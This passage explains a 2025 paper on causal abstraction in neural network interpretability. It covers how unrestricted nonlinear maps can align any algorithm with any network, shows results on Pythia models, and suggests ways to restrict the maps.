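Interventions test what a network uses, but they do not settle the matter if the map between activity and variables is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

One of their tasks gives a network two pairs of items and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. An algorithm for this task might first compute whether the items in the first pair match. To test whether the network computes this step, researchers run the algorithm on two inputs and copy the intermediate answer from one run into the other, which may change the output. They then imitate the swap in the network. An invertible map $\phi$ converts the network's activity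 vector for each input into new coordinates, the researchers copy some of these coordinates from one input to the other, and the inverse map converts the result back into an activity vector. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under four other assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must produce different activity vectors in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activity vector that leads to it. The network must also have room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.

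$\phi$ can work like a lookup table. Because each input has its own activity vector, $\phi$ can recover the input and write the algorithm's intermediate answers into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of $\phi$ can select an activity vector that produces the required output. This guarantees a perfect match, so the match provides no evidence for one algorithm over another.

Maps that researchers can train come surprisingly close to this. Reversible neural networks used as maps reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Nonlinear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with untrained models of every size tested. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training,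 even though those models never learned the task.

In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the relevant variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task. If a network uses something like the onion code, a linear map would miss it.

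Requiring the maps to work on new names is a more informative restriction. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test sentences shared no names. They had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than a general variable. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

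Researchers should therefore fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, test both maps on new names or combinations, and report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. A nonlinear map that transfers to new names in the trained network but not in the untrained one would be good evidence. Fixing the form of the nonlinearity in advance restricts the map further. For example, a circle with a period of seven days is nonlinear but has too few adjustable parameters to work as a lookup table for every sentence about weekdays.
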